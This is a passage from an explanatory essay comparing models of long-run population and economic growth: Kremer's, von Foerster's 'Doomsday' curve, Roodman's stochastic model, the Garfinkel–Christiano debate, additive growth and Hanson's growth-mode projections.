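| 0 | 100% | Never |
| 0.1 | 93% | 14.9 |
| 0.55 | 68% | 3.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 |

### More people, more ideas, more food

Kremer explains why *B* might be above zero by linking population and technology in both directions.

Kremer assumes Malthusian conditions, in which the amount of land is fixed and population adjusts at once to any improvement in technology, so income per person does not change. If land accounts for a third of production, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

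Population affects technology because every person has some chance of inventing something, and everybody can use the result. If that chance is the same in a large population as in a small one, twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. Writing *p* for population, *g* for each person's inventiveness and *a* for land's share of production, the two links combine into

growth rate of p = (g / a) × p

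This is the superexponential equation with *B* equal to 1.

The value of *B* depends on how inventions build on one another. Kremer's simplest version assumes that each inventor improves technology by a fixed percentage. If each inventor instead adds a fixed amount, percentage gains become harder as technology improves, and *B* falls to about two-thirds. Growth still accelerates because the number of inventors keeps rising. The acceleration ends only if the increasing difficulty of finding ideas outweighs the growth in the number of people looking for them.

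Kremer fitted the general equation to his population table and estimated *B* at 1.03 (standard error 0.08) with data up to 1980 and 1.22 (0.11) with data up to 1960. When he gave short and long periods equal weight, the estimates were 1.43 and 0.91. He advised caution because a wide range of values fitted almost equally well.

A correlation between population and growth does not show that people cause the growth, because technology might speed up by itself and population might follow. Kremer replies that, if that were so, doubling the level of technology would have to multiply its growth rate by eight. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not increase by anything close to that much.

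Kremer's other evidence comes from places that lost contact with one another when the seas rose at the end of the ice age. If larger populations invent faster, the larger landmasses should have advanced further. In 1500 the Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and mainland Australia 0.026. Tasmania's density was similar to Australia's, though its land was better, and Tasmanians lacked mainland tools such as the boomerang and spear-thrower. On tiny Flinders Island, people died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that the five places had a 1 in 120 chance of falling in this order at random. But a large continent also has more species worth domesticating, so its lead might come from its plants and animals rather than its number of inventors.

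Kremer's regressions imply much slower population growth over the farming era than his data show. To take the Old World from its density in 10,000 BCE to its density in 1500, he needs annual growth to rise by about 3.4 percentage points for every billion people, but his regressions on the world data give only about 0.5. With the lower figure, a world of 4 million people in 10,000 BCE would have had between 5 and 6 million in 1500, whereas his table has 425 million. Kremer acknowledges the mismatch and suggests several causes, including an estimate for 10,000 BCE that is too low.

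Kremer's regression fits well despite such a large miss because it measures errors in percentage points. In 4000 BCE, when the table puts the population at 7 million, the fitted line implies growth of about 0.004% a year and the table shows 0.069%. The table's figure is more than 15 times higher, but the gap of 0.065 percentage points is small next to modern growth of 2%. The good fit is therefore mainly evidence about recent centuries.

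### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

The best-known forecast from a superexponential equation predates Kremer's model by more than thirty years. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They argued that most species grow more slowly when crowded because individuals compete, but that a larger human population might grow faster because people communicate and cooperate.

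They gathered 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s and fitted the curve

population = 179 billion / (years left until doomsday)^0.99

In the notation above, *B* is about 1.01. The estimates typically lay within 7% of the curve. The best-fitting doomsday was 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calls the exact day a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

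The historian Alan MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, calls the paper a sensation that newspapers and magazines discussed around the world. The paper's most quoted line is that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death". Von Foerster and his colleagues did not expect this to happen, and they wanted societies to find a way to hold families to little more than two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, likewise reads the paper as tongue-in-cheek and thinks von Foerster's team expected social, biological or ecological limits to check growth.

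The formula seemed to work for three decades. The table compares the formula's mid-year values with Kremer's population figures up to 1990 and a United Nations figure for 2025.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter only around 1993, but its growth rate was already too high in the 1980s, at 2.4% a year compared with actual growth of 1.8%. Its population totals still looked right because they had started too low and were catching up with the real ones. A forecaster who checked only the totals would have noticed the failure more than a decade late.

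Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, under the formula, population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. On 13 November 2026, there were about 8.3 billion people. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations projections, gives 8.30 billion for 1 July 2026 and growth of 0.83% for the year, a doubling time of about 84 years. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for the same month.

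### Why population stopped accelerating

World population growth peaked in 1963 (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*). It then declined because people had fewer children, not because of war, famine or crowding. Roodman cites United Nations figures showing that the average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. This fall in births is close to what von Foerster and his colleagues had recommended, and it happened mostly as families grew richer.

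Kremer had built this reversal into the fuller version of his model. A population can grow only so fast, however good its technology. While technology improved slowly, extra births absorbed nearly all the gains and income hardly rose. As technology sped up, births could no longer keep pace, so income per person began to climb. Rising income increases the number of surviving children up to some level and then reduces it, perhaps because parents' time becomes more valuable and they spend more on each child's education. In this model, the acceleration ended because it raised incomes enough to slow population growth.

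Even in 1993, thirty years after the peak, Kremer found little evidence of a break by 1970 when he used his preferred test. He still believed the break was real because he could see that rising incomes were causing it.

Since population growth slowed, higher output no longer leads to faster population growth, so the superexponential equation no longer describes population. It may still describe output, depending on what drives innovation. Innovation should eventually slow too if it depends on the number of people, but a richer world with a stable population can keep accelerating if it depends on research spending. AI Impacts could not tell which of the two the historical pattern reflects, and thought a profound slowdown likely if it was population. Some forecasters expect AI to do the work of additional people, so that higher output would again expand the effective workforce.

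### What Roodman's random term adds

Roodman applied the equation to gross world product in a paper that he wrote in 2020 and posted to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026. Earlier authors had mostly drawn a smooth curve through the data and treated the gaps as errors. Roodman made chance part of the process. In his model, the change in output *Y* over a very short time *dt* is

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

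The term with *s* is the superexponential growth already described. When δ is negative, the term with δ is a constant percentage loss, such as from forgotten skills or decaying buildings. The last term adds random shocks, *dW*, whose strength depends on σ and on the size of the economy. Roodman chose this term's exact form partly because it makes the equation solvable, and he warns that the model may therefore be wrong about how random history has been.

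Shocks in this model have lasting effects because a smaller economy grows more slowly. A plague, for example, shrinks the economy and so delays its next doubling. In his account for Open Philanthropy, Roodman ran twenty simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE. Output became infinite before 3000 BCE in one simulation, but in others it was still finite in 5000 CE.

The random term also lets Roodman treat observations 5,000 years apart consistently with observations nine years apart. Kremer's method does not do this, and it is less precise if Roodman's model is right. When Roodman applied both methods to histories he had simulated with a known *B*, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.136 with Kremer's method and 0.05 with his own.

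A model with shocks can give a probability that growth never becomes infinite. Roodman hoped this would soften the prediction of a singularity.

#### The estimates

Roodman estimated *B* with four versions of the output series, which differ in whether they include Deevey's guesses for the time before 10,000 BCE and whether they use yearly figures after 1950 or one per decade.

| Series begins | Every year after 1950 | One figure per decade after 1950 |
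|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | 0.518 | 0.629 |
| 10,000 BCE | 0.429 | 0.552 |

He mildly prefers 0.552 (standard error 0.05) because he thinks annual figures pull the estimate down by including booms and recessions that soon reverse. But switching from decades to years changes *B* by more than two standard errors, so the true uncertainty is larger than the standard error.

Other estimates for output are similar. AI Impacts found that each doubling of the world economy multiplied the output added per year by between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75. Exponential growth would only double it, so *B* is between 0.5 and 0.75. This estimate uses De Long's series, which shares most of its early population figures with Roodman's, so the agreement is weak support for these values of *B*.

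Roodman's estimate of *B* for population is about half of Kremer's 1.03, probably because Kremer's method mostly reflects the modern rise in growth. In Kremer's table, population was about five times larger in 1960 than in 1700 and was growing six times as fast, which implies a *B* of about 1.1. Between 4000 BCE and 1960, population grew 430-fold and its growth rate rose 29-fold, which implies a *B* of only 0.55.

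#### The explosion date

With the preferred estimates, output reaches infinity by 2047 in half of the simulations that start from its 2019 level, with a standard error of eight years. Even with the random term, the probability that output never reaches infinity is only about 1 in 10^69.

The date assumes that growth immediately returns to a much faster rate. Ignoring shocks, the waiting-time formula with a *B* of 0.55 puts the singularity 28 years away only if growth was about 6.5% a year in 2019. World output had grown by about 3.7% a year since 2000. At that rate, the formula gives a date in the late 2060s.

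The predicted date also depends on which years of data are used. When Roodman ended his series in 2000, the median explosion year was 2031. Adding data through 2019 moved it to 2047. AI Impacts extrapolated from separate periods of history. Growth in the first five centuries CE gave dates between 1700 and 2000, growth in the next five gave about 2100, and growth between 1300 and 1950 gave the late 20th century. All of these dates except 2100 have passed.

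To check the effect of errors in the early data, Roodman lowered all the uncertain figures together and then raised them together, changing the oldest by a factor of 2.7. The median year moved only to 2050 and 2043, so a shared bias matters little. This is a weaker test of errors that change the shape of the record, such as a figure for 5000 BCE that is too low while the figures on either side are right.

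#### When the series starts earlier

Starting in 1 million BCE changes the date modestly, to 2060 or 2041 depending on the modern data, but greatly changes how likely the rise of civilization appears. From 1 million BCE, the model fitted to annual modern data gives a 0.978 probability that growth never explodes. From 10,000 BCE, the preferred model puts that probability at 1.63 × 10^−10, or about one in six billion.

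The loss term explains most of this reversal. A small economy tends to shrink because it loses more to decay than it gains from reinvestment, while a larger one tends to grow. Roodman's estimates for the long series put the break-even point at roughly $77 million a year, enough to support about 190,000 people at subsistence. Deevey's guess for 1 million BCE is 125,000 people, so the simulated economy starts below break-even and usually dwindles. Only one of the 99 simulated histories that Roodman plotted from that starting point took off.

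Roodman offers two interpretations. Humanity may have been extremely lucky, and only a lucky species would have survived to study the question. Or the model may leave out something important, and he is certain it does. The second interpretation is much easier to believe, especially since the result depends on whether Deevey's guess is slightly above or below a threshold.

### Where the model fits badly

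The preferred model at first appears to fit very well, with most observations between the 40th and 60th percentiles of histories simulated from 10,000 BCE. A test also rejects a single constant growth rate, but this does not rule out Hanson's sequence of constant rates.

But this comparison uses a model that Roodman fitted to the whole record, so it already reflects what happened later. As a harder test, he fitted the model only to the data before each observation and measured how surprising the next one was. Output in 1820 was $741 billion, at the 95th percentile of what the model predicted from earlier data. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to fit the model by then included the start of the industrial acceleration. Since 1960, growth has been slower than predicted.

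The surprises form two runs, whereas if the model were right, a high surprise would be no more likely to follow another high one than to follow a low one. Roodman concludes that 19th-century growth broke with the past and that the model also cannot explain the steadier growth of recent decades.

The model does worse with other measures. For population, the median explosion year is 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. For income per person, *B* rises to 1.7 because income grew so late and so suddenly, and the typical simulated history explodes by 6600 BCE.

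### Interpreting the infinite date

No economy can become infinite, so the model must stop holding before the predicted date. Roodman suggests that the equation leaves out the time inventions take to spread, changes in people's behaviour, and the limits of energy and natural resources. He ran a version in which production uses up resources. Output took off about a thousand years sooner, because resources had been accumulating, and then fell to nearly zero as they ran out. An accelerating model can therefore match the past and still end in collapse. Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that growth is unstable and could either accelerate greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or lead to disaster.

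The Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev, who has also fitted such curves, interprets the singularity date as roughly when acceleration gives way to slowdown. Von Foerster's date for population has now passed, and the outcome fits Korotayev's interpretation better than a literal explosion. But the population growth rate began to fall 63 years before that date, so the date was a poor guide to the timing of the slowdown.

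### Farming as a ripple on the curve

In Kremer's model, the invention of agriculture is a rise in the level of technology, and the same rules of growth apply before and after it. Better technology increases the number of people the land can support, and the larger population then invents faster.

Roodman makes the same point with a graph. Each step up is a tenfold increase in output, and each step to the right is a tenfold reduction in the years left until 2047. On this graph, a superexponential economy follows a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions are small fluctuations around it.

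The undulations are larger than they look. In his Open Philanthropy account, Roodman extends the line to $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. Because the line is straight, these two points are enough to estimate its values for earlier dates.

| Year | Output on the line | Output in Roodman's series |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | $1.5 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 5000 BCE | $4 billion | $2 billion |
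| 1 CE | $37 billion | $78 billion |
| 1000 | $122 billion | $120 billion |
| 1820 | $1.9 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| 2019 | $79 trillion | $74 trillion |

Output was half the line's value in 5000 BCE and twice its value in 1 CE. Between those dates, output rose nearly fortyfold, while the line rises only ninefold. Output grew about 16 times as fast in those five thousand years as in the previous five thousand, but on the line the growth rate only a little more than doubles. This departure looks small on the graph because the scale covers a 46,000-fold increase in output.

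Population figures for 5000 BCE could easily be off by a factor of two, and McEvedy and Jones largely assumed the slow start followed by fast growth. The data are therefore too uncertain for this discrepancy to show that the curve is wrong about farming, or for the good fit to show that the curve is right.

Roodman's preferred series starts in 10,000 BCE and contains no foraging era, so it cannot show how growth changed when farming began. He justifies the start date partly by the evolution of language 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, after which people could share ideas much more easily. That is a good reason to drop the figures for 1 million and 300,000 BCE, but not the one for 25,000 BCE, when foragers could already talk. Only the poor quality of the early estimates justifies leaving that figure out.

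Roodman's test for surprises, which identified the industrial acceleration, does not work for farming either. There are so few early observations that the fitting procedure often fails, and its results become stable only around 1500. To test whether farming broke with the past, he would have to fit the model to the foraging era alone. Deevey's three figures and the one for 10,000 BCE give only three growth rates, too few to estimate the model's four unknown constants.

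## Whether the record shows separate steps, one curve or neither

Hanson's growth modes and Roodman's single curve are based on nearly the same figures after 10,000 BCE, and both fit them reasonably well. In 2020 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, posted *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* on a forum. Roodman and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied at length in the comments.

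Garfinkel found very little support for the claim that, from the start of farming until the 20th century, the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the world economy. Growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but a one-off change at that time fits the evidence at least as well as the continuation of an old trend.

Hanson's and Roodman's readings differ most over the years between the spread of farming and about 1700.

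### Growth before 1700

Garfinkel fitted the superexponential equation to population figures from 10,000 BCE to 1700 and estimated that *B* was between about −0.2 and 0.5. World population grew roughly 150-fold over that period, so a *B* of 0.5 would mean that the growth rate rose twelvefold, and a *B* of −0.2 that it fell by nearly two-thirds. The figures are therefore consistent with strong acceleration, steady growth or a slowdown. When Garfinkel added later data, *B* became significantly greater than zero only once the data extended to about 1750.

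That regression gives every interval between two estimates the same weight, although some last thousands of years and others a century. When Garfinkel weighted the intervals by length, *B* was significantly above zero for most of the period. But this result came mostly from one interval, 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Without it, *B* was again not significantly above zero until roughly the Industrial Revolution. McEvedy and Jones largely assumed the slow growth in that interval. On Hanson's reading, that growth was also part of the shift from foraging to farming, not of acceleration within the farming era.

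Including modern data does not help to separate the two readings. Garfinkel pointed out that a history with no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards would also give a positive *B*, even though it contains one jump and no trend. In his view, Kremer's regressions on the full table show only that the growth rate has risen. Roodman objected that Kremer also checked whether the errors were independent. A smooth curve fitted to a single jump would tend to be wrong in the same direction for long stretches, which such a check can detect. The check is weak for the farming era, though, because there are so few ancient figures.

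### Running later growth backwards

Christiano thought it better to compare growth at widely separated dates than to run a regression on many short intervals. Suppose the world grew fivefold between 1 and 1700 CE, and had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years. Growth over those earlier years would have been

5^(10,000 / 1,700) ≈ 13,000-fold

This would imply a world population of only about 13,000 in 10,000 BCE, counting back from 168 million in 1 CE. The usual figure of 4 million implies 42-fold growth, and the HYDE growth rates listed in *The lost millennium* compound to about 52-fold growth. Christiano concluded that, if the figures for 1 to 1700 are right, population grew much faster in that period than it had on average before.

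The calculation is very sensitive to the population in 1 CE, as Christiano acknowledged. If the world only doubled between 1 and 1500, the same method gives about 100-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years, which is far more plausible. Fivefold growth is also high for population, which rose about 3.6-fold, from 168 million to around 600 million in 1700. The table below varies only the population in 1 CE, with 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and 600 million in 1700 throughout.

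| Population in 1 CE (millions) | Growth from 1 to 1700 | Growth over the previous 10,000 years at the same rate | Growth from 4 million in 10,000 BCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 5.0-fold | 13,000-fold | 30-fold |
| 168 | 3.6-fold | 1,800-fold | 42-fold |
| 252 | 2.4-fold | 160-fold | 63-fold |
| 290 | 2.1-fold | 72-fold | 73-fold |

If the population in 1 CE was about 290 million, the last two columns match, meaning the average growth rate was the same before and after that date. That population is 73% above the usual estimate and just inside HYDE's range of ±75%. Growth could therefore have been steady since the first crops, but only if the usual estimate is far too low.

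The starting date matters even more than the figure for 1 CE. In Hanson's model, farming became the larger mode only around 5000 BCE, so a fairer test of that model starts there. Population grew 34-fold from 5 million in 5000 BCE to 168 million in 1 CE. At the average rate of the later 3.6-fold growth, it would have grown 42-fold over those five thousand years, which is close. On the standard figures, then, growth rates averaged over long periods were about the same before and after 1 CE, and most of the gap that Christiano found comes from slow growth in the millennia before 5000 BCE. Garfinkel's curve-fitting supports this. From 5000 BCE until a couple of centuries before the Industrial Revolution, an exponential fitted better than a superexponential curve with a *B* of 1.

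Christiano was suspicious of such starting dates. The archaeological papers that Garfinkel used often attributed a surge in population to the beginning of "intensive agriculture" in a region. Christiano asked whether that term was defined independently of population growth, since people in most of these places had farmed earlier and the date seemed to mark only when growth picked up. Garfinkel did not know. If researchers date the farming era from the moment growth sped up, they are more likely to find steady growth after it.

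The long averages also hide a slump in population growth. In McEvedy and Jones's figures, as *The lost millennium* reports them, population grew by 0.137% a year from 1000 to 200 BCE, by 0.062% from then to 1 CE, and by 0.044% over the next thousand years. Growth then recovered to about 0.08% a year between 1000 and 1500, despite the Mongol conquests and the Black Death. If larger populations grow faster, growth in the first millennium CE should have been the fastest up to that time. Defenders of the single curve therefore have to attribute the slump to a very long run of bad luck. Christiano noted that anyone who discards the figures for 1 to 1500 as unreliable also discards this evidence against the curve.

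### Simplicity and the centuries after 1500

Christiano also argued that a series of three exponentials starts at a disadvantage because it has more adjustable parameters. As a hypothetical example, suppose a researcher considers two kinds of model equally likely, one with three parameters and the other a sum of three exponentials with six, and each parameter can take ten distinguishable values. The three-parameter model has 1,000 versions, each with a starting probability of 1 in 2,000. The six-parameter model has a million versions, each with a starting probability of 1 in 2 million. To end up equally likely, the best six-parameter version has to make the data 1,000 times more probable than the best three-parameter version does.

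Christiano thought three exponentials also fit the data after 1500 very badly, and those are the best data available. Hanson's work supports this, since the sum of exponentials fitted well only with an extra mode that corresponds to nothing in particular. Christiano thought people took the three exponentials seriously mainly because of a folk belief that farming and industry were separate revolutions. He thought Garfinkel could not fairly use that belief to promote one hypothesis while dismissing other guesswork about the past.

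How much the recent centuries should count depends on whether growth is about equally likely to accelerate in each doubling of world output, as Christiano supposed, or in each century. Only about seven of the 15 or 16 doublings since 10,000 BCE came before 1500, so on Christiano's assumption the last five centuries are more informative than the eleven millennia before them. The farming era counts for much more if the chance is equal in each century.

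Garfinkel accepted that simplicity matters, but he thought economic life had changed too much for one equation with stable values to describe it. Human evolution may have driven much of the growth among foragers. Farmers could accumulate capital by clearing land, improving their crops and keeping more draft animals, while foragers who moved from camp to camp could accumulate hardly any. Industrial societies later turned to fossil fuels, so they no longer had to get nearly all their energy for production and transport from plants, through muscle power or firewood. He added that a version of Kremer's theory oddly implies that if as many people had been alive in 10,000 BCE as in 2020, those foragers would soon have been innovating much faster than people do today. Roodman replied that economists usually count institutions and culture as part of technology, and these might also improve faster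 when more societies are trying out different arrangements.

Garfinkel was not very concerned about the poor fit after 1500. He saw no reason why the change from farming to industry should look like a sum of exponentials, especially when industry spread so unevenly. Maize and potatoes from the Americas had also helped populations surge in Europe and China, which he regarded as something of a fluke. The Industrial Revolution began in Britain, while China, with about 30 times as many people, made very little technical progress. This is hard to explain if population drives innovation.

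Christiano considered a lag of a few centuries between Europe and China ordinary noise in a model whose random variation runs to about 500 years. Garfinkel had also listed seven ways in which industrial societies differ from farming ones, from their sources of energy to their laws. Christiano argued that these changes would add up to a gradual acceleration unless something made all seven happen together. Garfinkel replied that one change may have set off the next. In the economic historian Robert Allen's account, for instance, expanding trade raised English wages, and high wages alongside cheap coal made it worthwhile to develop labour-saving machines.

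If Garfinkel is right, the industrial acceleration had its own causes, and we can learn little about them from the earlier acceleration at the start of farming.

### Which errors count against a model

Roodman thought that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* is 1, as Kremer found, when the important question was whether it is above zero. In the usual figures, population rises 42-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE. The growth rate would then rise 42-fold if *B* is 1, but only about 6.5-fold if *B* is 0.5. Garfinkel agreed that *B* above zero was the more important hypothesis and that he had mixed the two in places. The top of Garfinkel's range, 0.5, is close to Roodman's estimate for population, so Garfinkel's regression does not clearly reject the curve that Roodman defends.

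Roodman also criticized almost everyone in the debate, including Hanson, for fitting curves to population data without stating how the errors should behave. Any curve can be made to fit if every gap between it and the data is called an error. To rank two models, a researcher must first state what errors to expect, for example that each is independent of the last. An S-curve that flattens in 1950 while population keeps climbing then fails, because all its later errors have the same sign. Roodman thought Kremer was the only earlier researcher he knew of who had done this properly, and even Kremer ignored how a shock in one decade affects growth in the following ones.

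Garfinkel accepted this criticism too and proposed a test. He would consider the data inconsistent with the single curve if *B* came out significantly below 0.5 when estimated from accurate data for 5000 BCE to 1700 with a realistic treatment of chance. His own regression assumed normally distributed errors, and he gave it little weight because the figures were so poor.

Roodman in turn conceded that growth may have sped up in episodes, partly because his own model did not predict the output of 1820. But he had not seen a simple theory that produces such episodes from the state of the economy at each moment. Garfinkel pointed to existing growth models that do something similar for industry, including one in which an industrial sector overtakes farming once technology reaches a certain level.

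### Found food and grown food

Although he favoured continuous acceleration, Christiano made an exception for farming. He divided food into what people find, which fluctuates but may have no upward trend, and what they make, which can grow steadily from a tiny beginning. Adding the two produces a break in growth, as in Hanson's sum of exponentials, but here there is a physical reason to treat the terms separately. Christiano allowed that the break would be less sharp if better tools also helped people find food. He knew of no comparably convincing reason for a sudden change in the last 10,000 years, and people had offered too many explanations of the Industrial Revolution for any one to stand out.

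This concession makes farming the best candidate for a real step. But the evidence for that step is much weaker than the evidence for the industrial one, and the argument fails if foragers' numbers were already rising about as fast as farmers' later did, as radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado suggest. Even if the argument holds, farming is a reason to expect a break when a new sector grows much faster than the old economy and does not depend on it, but not to expect breaks at regular intervals. Christiano thought an automated sector might behave this way. If it doubled every year or two, it would add about 5 percentage points to annual growth by the time it made up a tenth of the economy. But he expected automation and the rest of the economy to depend on each other enough to soften the change.

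Growth before farming could also count against the single curve. Christiano agreed that the curve would have a problem if forager populations had not grown at all, because it requires even small populations to grow slowly. With a *B* of about 0.55 and a singularity in 2047, the curve implies that world population took about 14,000 years to rise from 1 million to 4 million. Deevey's figures put that rise at 290,000 years, about twenty times as long. Roodman's full model can fit such slow growth through its loss term, but the later rise of civilization then looks like extraordinary luck. Christiano thought forager growth was probably slow but not zero, and doubted that any figures from before 10,000 BCE were good enough to tell.

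### S-curves and irregular growth

World growth could also be a chain of S-curves, rather than a single curve or a series of steady exponentials. Garfinkel described a common view in which each era begins with a breakthrough and a surge, after which growth slows until the next breakthrough. The economic historian Anton Howes, who joined the discussion, gave a reason to expect this shape, which is that the gains from every improvement run out. The first farms to replace ploughs with tractors gain a great deal, later ones gain less, and eventually every farm has a tractor. Growth looks exponential only when such improvements follow one another closely.

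In McEvedy and Jones's figures, growth peaked in the first millennium BCE and then slowed for about a thousand years, which fits an S-curve. But the recovery after 1000 CE would need a second S-curve, with no breakthrough on the scale of farming to begin it, and a model that allows a new curve whenever growth picks up can fit any history.

Of the alternatives, Garfinkel preferred the idea that growth in each era may have been irregular and hard to describe, but with a rough ceiling on its speed. Farming would then have raised the ceiling without setting a steady rate. This fits the regional booms and busts in the radiocarbon record. Christiano, by contrast, thought the regional records looked much like single runs of a continuous model with random shocks. Researchers could fit two spliced curves to each region, but the break came at a different date each time.

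He also argued that a looser theory makes the future harder to predict but no safer. If revolutions happen but nobody can describe them in advance, a forecaster can say only that growth sometimes speeds up and might do so soon. Garfinkel agreed, and thought this ignorance might be the correct position.

### Additive growth

A more recent proposal is that growth is slower than exponential. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output an economy gets from given quantities of labour and capital. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) argues that TFP rises by a steady amount, rather than by the steady percentage that most growth theory assumes.

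Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, tested this on American data from 1890 to 2022. With TFP set at 1 in 1947, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year, so its growth rate fell from 2.5% to 1.25% after 40 years, when TFP had doubled, and to 1% after 60. In the superexponential equation, this corresponds to a *B* of −1 for TFP. The researchers gave the additive model a starting probability of 10% and updated it according to how well each model forecast TFP ten years ahead. The probability was close to 100% by the end of the sample. The additive model also forecast better in nearly all of the 23 countries they examined. In a July 2026 version, Jones and colleagues keep the strong claim for the United States, where they call growth "conditionally additive", and describe the international data as consistent with it.

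This result counts only indirectly against the steady exponential growth that Hanson's model assumes within the industrial era. Output also depends on capital and the number of workers, so it can grow faster than TFP.

A straight line fits badly over longer periods. *Is growth linear, not exponential?* points out that the best estimates of very long-run output rise faster than an exponential, so Philippon has to let the yearly gain jump at certain dates. Jones and colleagues put the jumps at about 1650, 1830 and 1930. All the acceleration happens at these breaks, and percentage growth slows between them, much as in a chain of S-curves. Neither of their models could have forecast the jump of the 1930s. Their earliest period begins in 1650, so they have no evidence about the farming revolution.

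### How much depends on 5000 BCE

Each form of growth implies a different population halfway between the first crops and 1 CE. The table compares four growth paths from 4 million people in 10,000 BCE to 168 million in 1 CE, along with Hanson's CES fit, which passes close to both figures. The additive row uses Kremer's assumption that a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

| Form of growth | Population in 5000 BCE (millions) |
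|---|---|
| Additive growth of technology | 45 |
| Exponential | 26 |
| Superexponential, *B* = 0.55 | 11 |
| Superexponential, *B* = 1 | 8 |
| Hanson's hunting and farming modes | 5 |

The usual estimate of 5 million people in 5000 BCE supports Hanson's model, which he fitted to that estimate. Blaxter's 40 million would support additive growth. HYDE follows McEvedy and Jones closely for most dates, but *The lost millennium* lists HYDE growth rates that would turn 4 million people into about 17 million by 5000 BCE. That is between the exponential and superexponential figures. Determining which reading is right therefore requires knowing the population in 5000 BCE to within a factor of two, but the published guesses differ by a factor of eight.

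### What the disputants leave open

Garfinkel hoped that archaeology would provide better evidence than these guesses. He expected a more rigorous analysis of the radiocarbon data by Alex Lintz to supersede most of his own work on them, but Lintz does not appear to have published one. Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that radiocarbon dates are almost useless for choosing between the readings. Christiano expected not to trust them at all for periods when people were changing how they lived and what they left behind.

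The three ended closer to agreement than they began. Garfinkel leaned towards a one-off industrial change but called the noisy single curve comparably plausible, and he thought researchers knew little about growth rates before industry. Christiano still preferred continuous acceleration, mainly for its simplicity, but accepted that the data cannot show whether growth was already rising much before the Industrial Revolution. Asked what history implies about a further acceleration soon, he answered "maybe, maybe not". Roodman doubted that elaborate mathematics could extract more from such bad data than a verbal argument could, and gave significant weight to the possibility that growth will not accelerate again.

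Holden Karnofsky, who had relied on Roodman's curve in a series of essays about the coming century, responded to the dispute in *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes. He still judged the curve a reasonable but ambiguous fit. He suggested that perfect information might show a mixture, with continuous acceleration in some periods and distinct growth modes in others.

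## Projecting the next growth mode from the farming transition

To forecast the next growth mode from past ones, Hanson assumed that the speed-up from one mode to the next and the number of times output doubles during a mode are each drawn at random from a probability distribution that never changes. Past values of each can then be used as a sample from which to guess the next one.

No economic theory requires these distributions to stay fixed. Hanson relied on an apparent regularity in a graph of growth rates against the size of the economy, where the steps between modes looked similar in height and width.

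### A doubling time measured in weeks

In Hanson's CES fit, hunting doubled every 224,000 years and farming every 909, so farming was about 246 times faster. The industrial mode doubles every 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks. If the next mode is faster than industry by the same ratio, it will double every 329 / 246 = 1.3 weeks. The other two ratios give similar results. (Hanson used unrounded figures.)

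| Past transition | Speed-up | Next doubling time (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Brain growth to hunting | about 150 | 2.1 |
| Hunting to farming | 246 | 1.3 |
| Farming to industry | 144 | 2.3 |

An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67 million-fold in a year. Hanson called the result "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

The precision of this projection depends on the CES fit. Hanson's other model, the sum of four exponentials, has an industrial doubling time of 15 years and four past speed-ups of very different sizes. Depending on which speed-up is repeated, the next doubling time would be about three weeks, five weeks, one year or four years. When Hanson first announced the idea in 1998, his range was one month to four years.

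In his 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, he combines the 15-year doubling time with speed-ups of 60-fold to 250-fold and puts the next doubling time between a week and a month. But dividing 15 years by those speed-ups gives a range of about three weeks to three months. The published range fits the six-year figure that the article left out.

The CES power determines how much warning people would have. In the 2004 essay that Finney circulated, Hanson imagined a transition as gradual as the industrial one. In his scenario, world growth is 6% a year in 2040, rises in 2041 by no more than a normal fluctuation, and then reaches 8%, 14%, 50%, 150% and 500% in the next five years. The excess over 6% roughly quadruples each year, which follows from the CES formula. A mode that doubles every 2.3 weeks doubles about 23 times a year. With a power of 0.094, each doubling raises its small initial weight in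 total growth by about 7%, which compounds to a little over fourfold in a year.

If the next transition followed the pattern of the farming transition, with its power of 2.4, the new mode's weight would rise from 10% to 90% in about six weeks, compared with three years in the gradual case.

### When the next mode would arrive

Hanson estimated when the next growth mode would begin by assuming that the industrial mode will last for as many doublings as an earlier mode did. His estimate depends on which earlier mode he used and on what he counted.

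| What Hanson counted | If industry lasts as long as farming | As long as hunting | As long as brain growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CES fit: growth in output due to industry | 1976 | 1996 | 2072 |
| CES fit: doublings of the industrial term after it becomes the larger | 2067 | 2075 | 2120 |
| Sum of exponentials: growth in output | 2032 | 2066 | 2162 |

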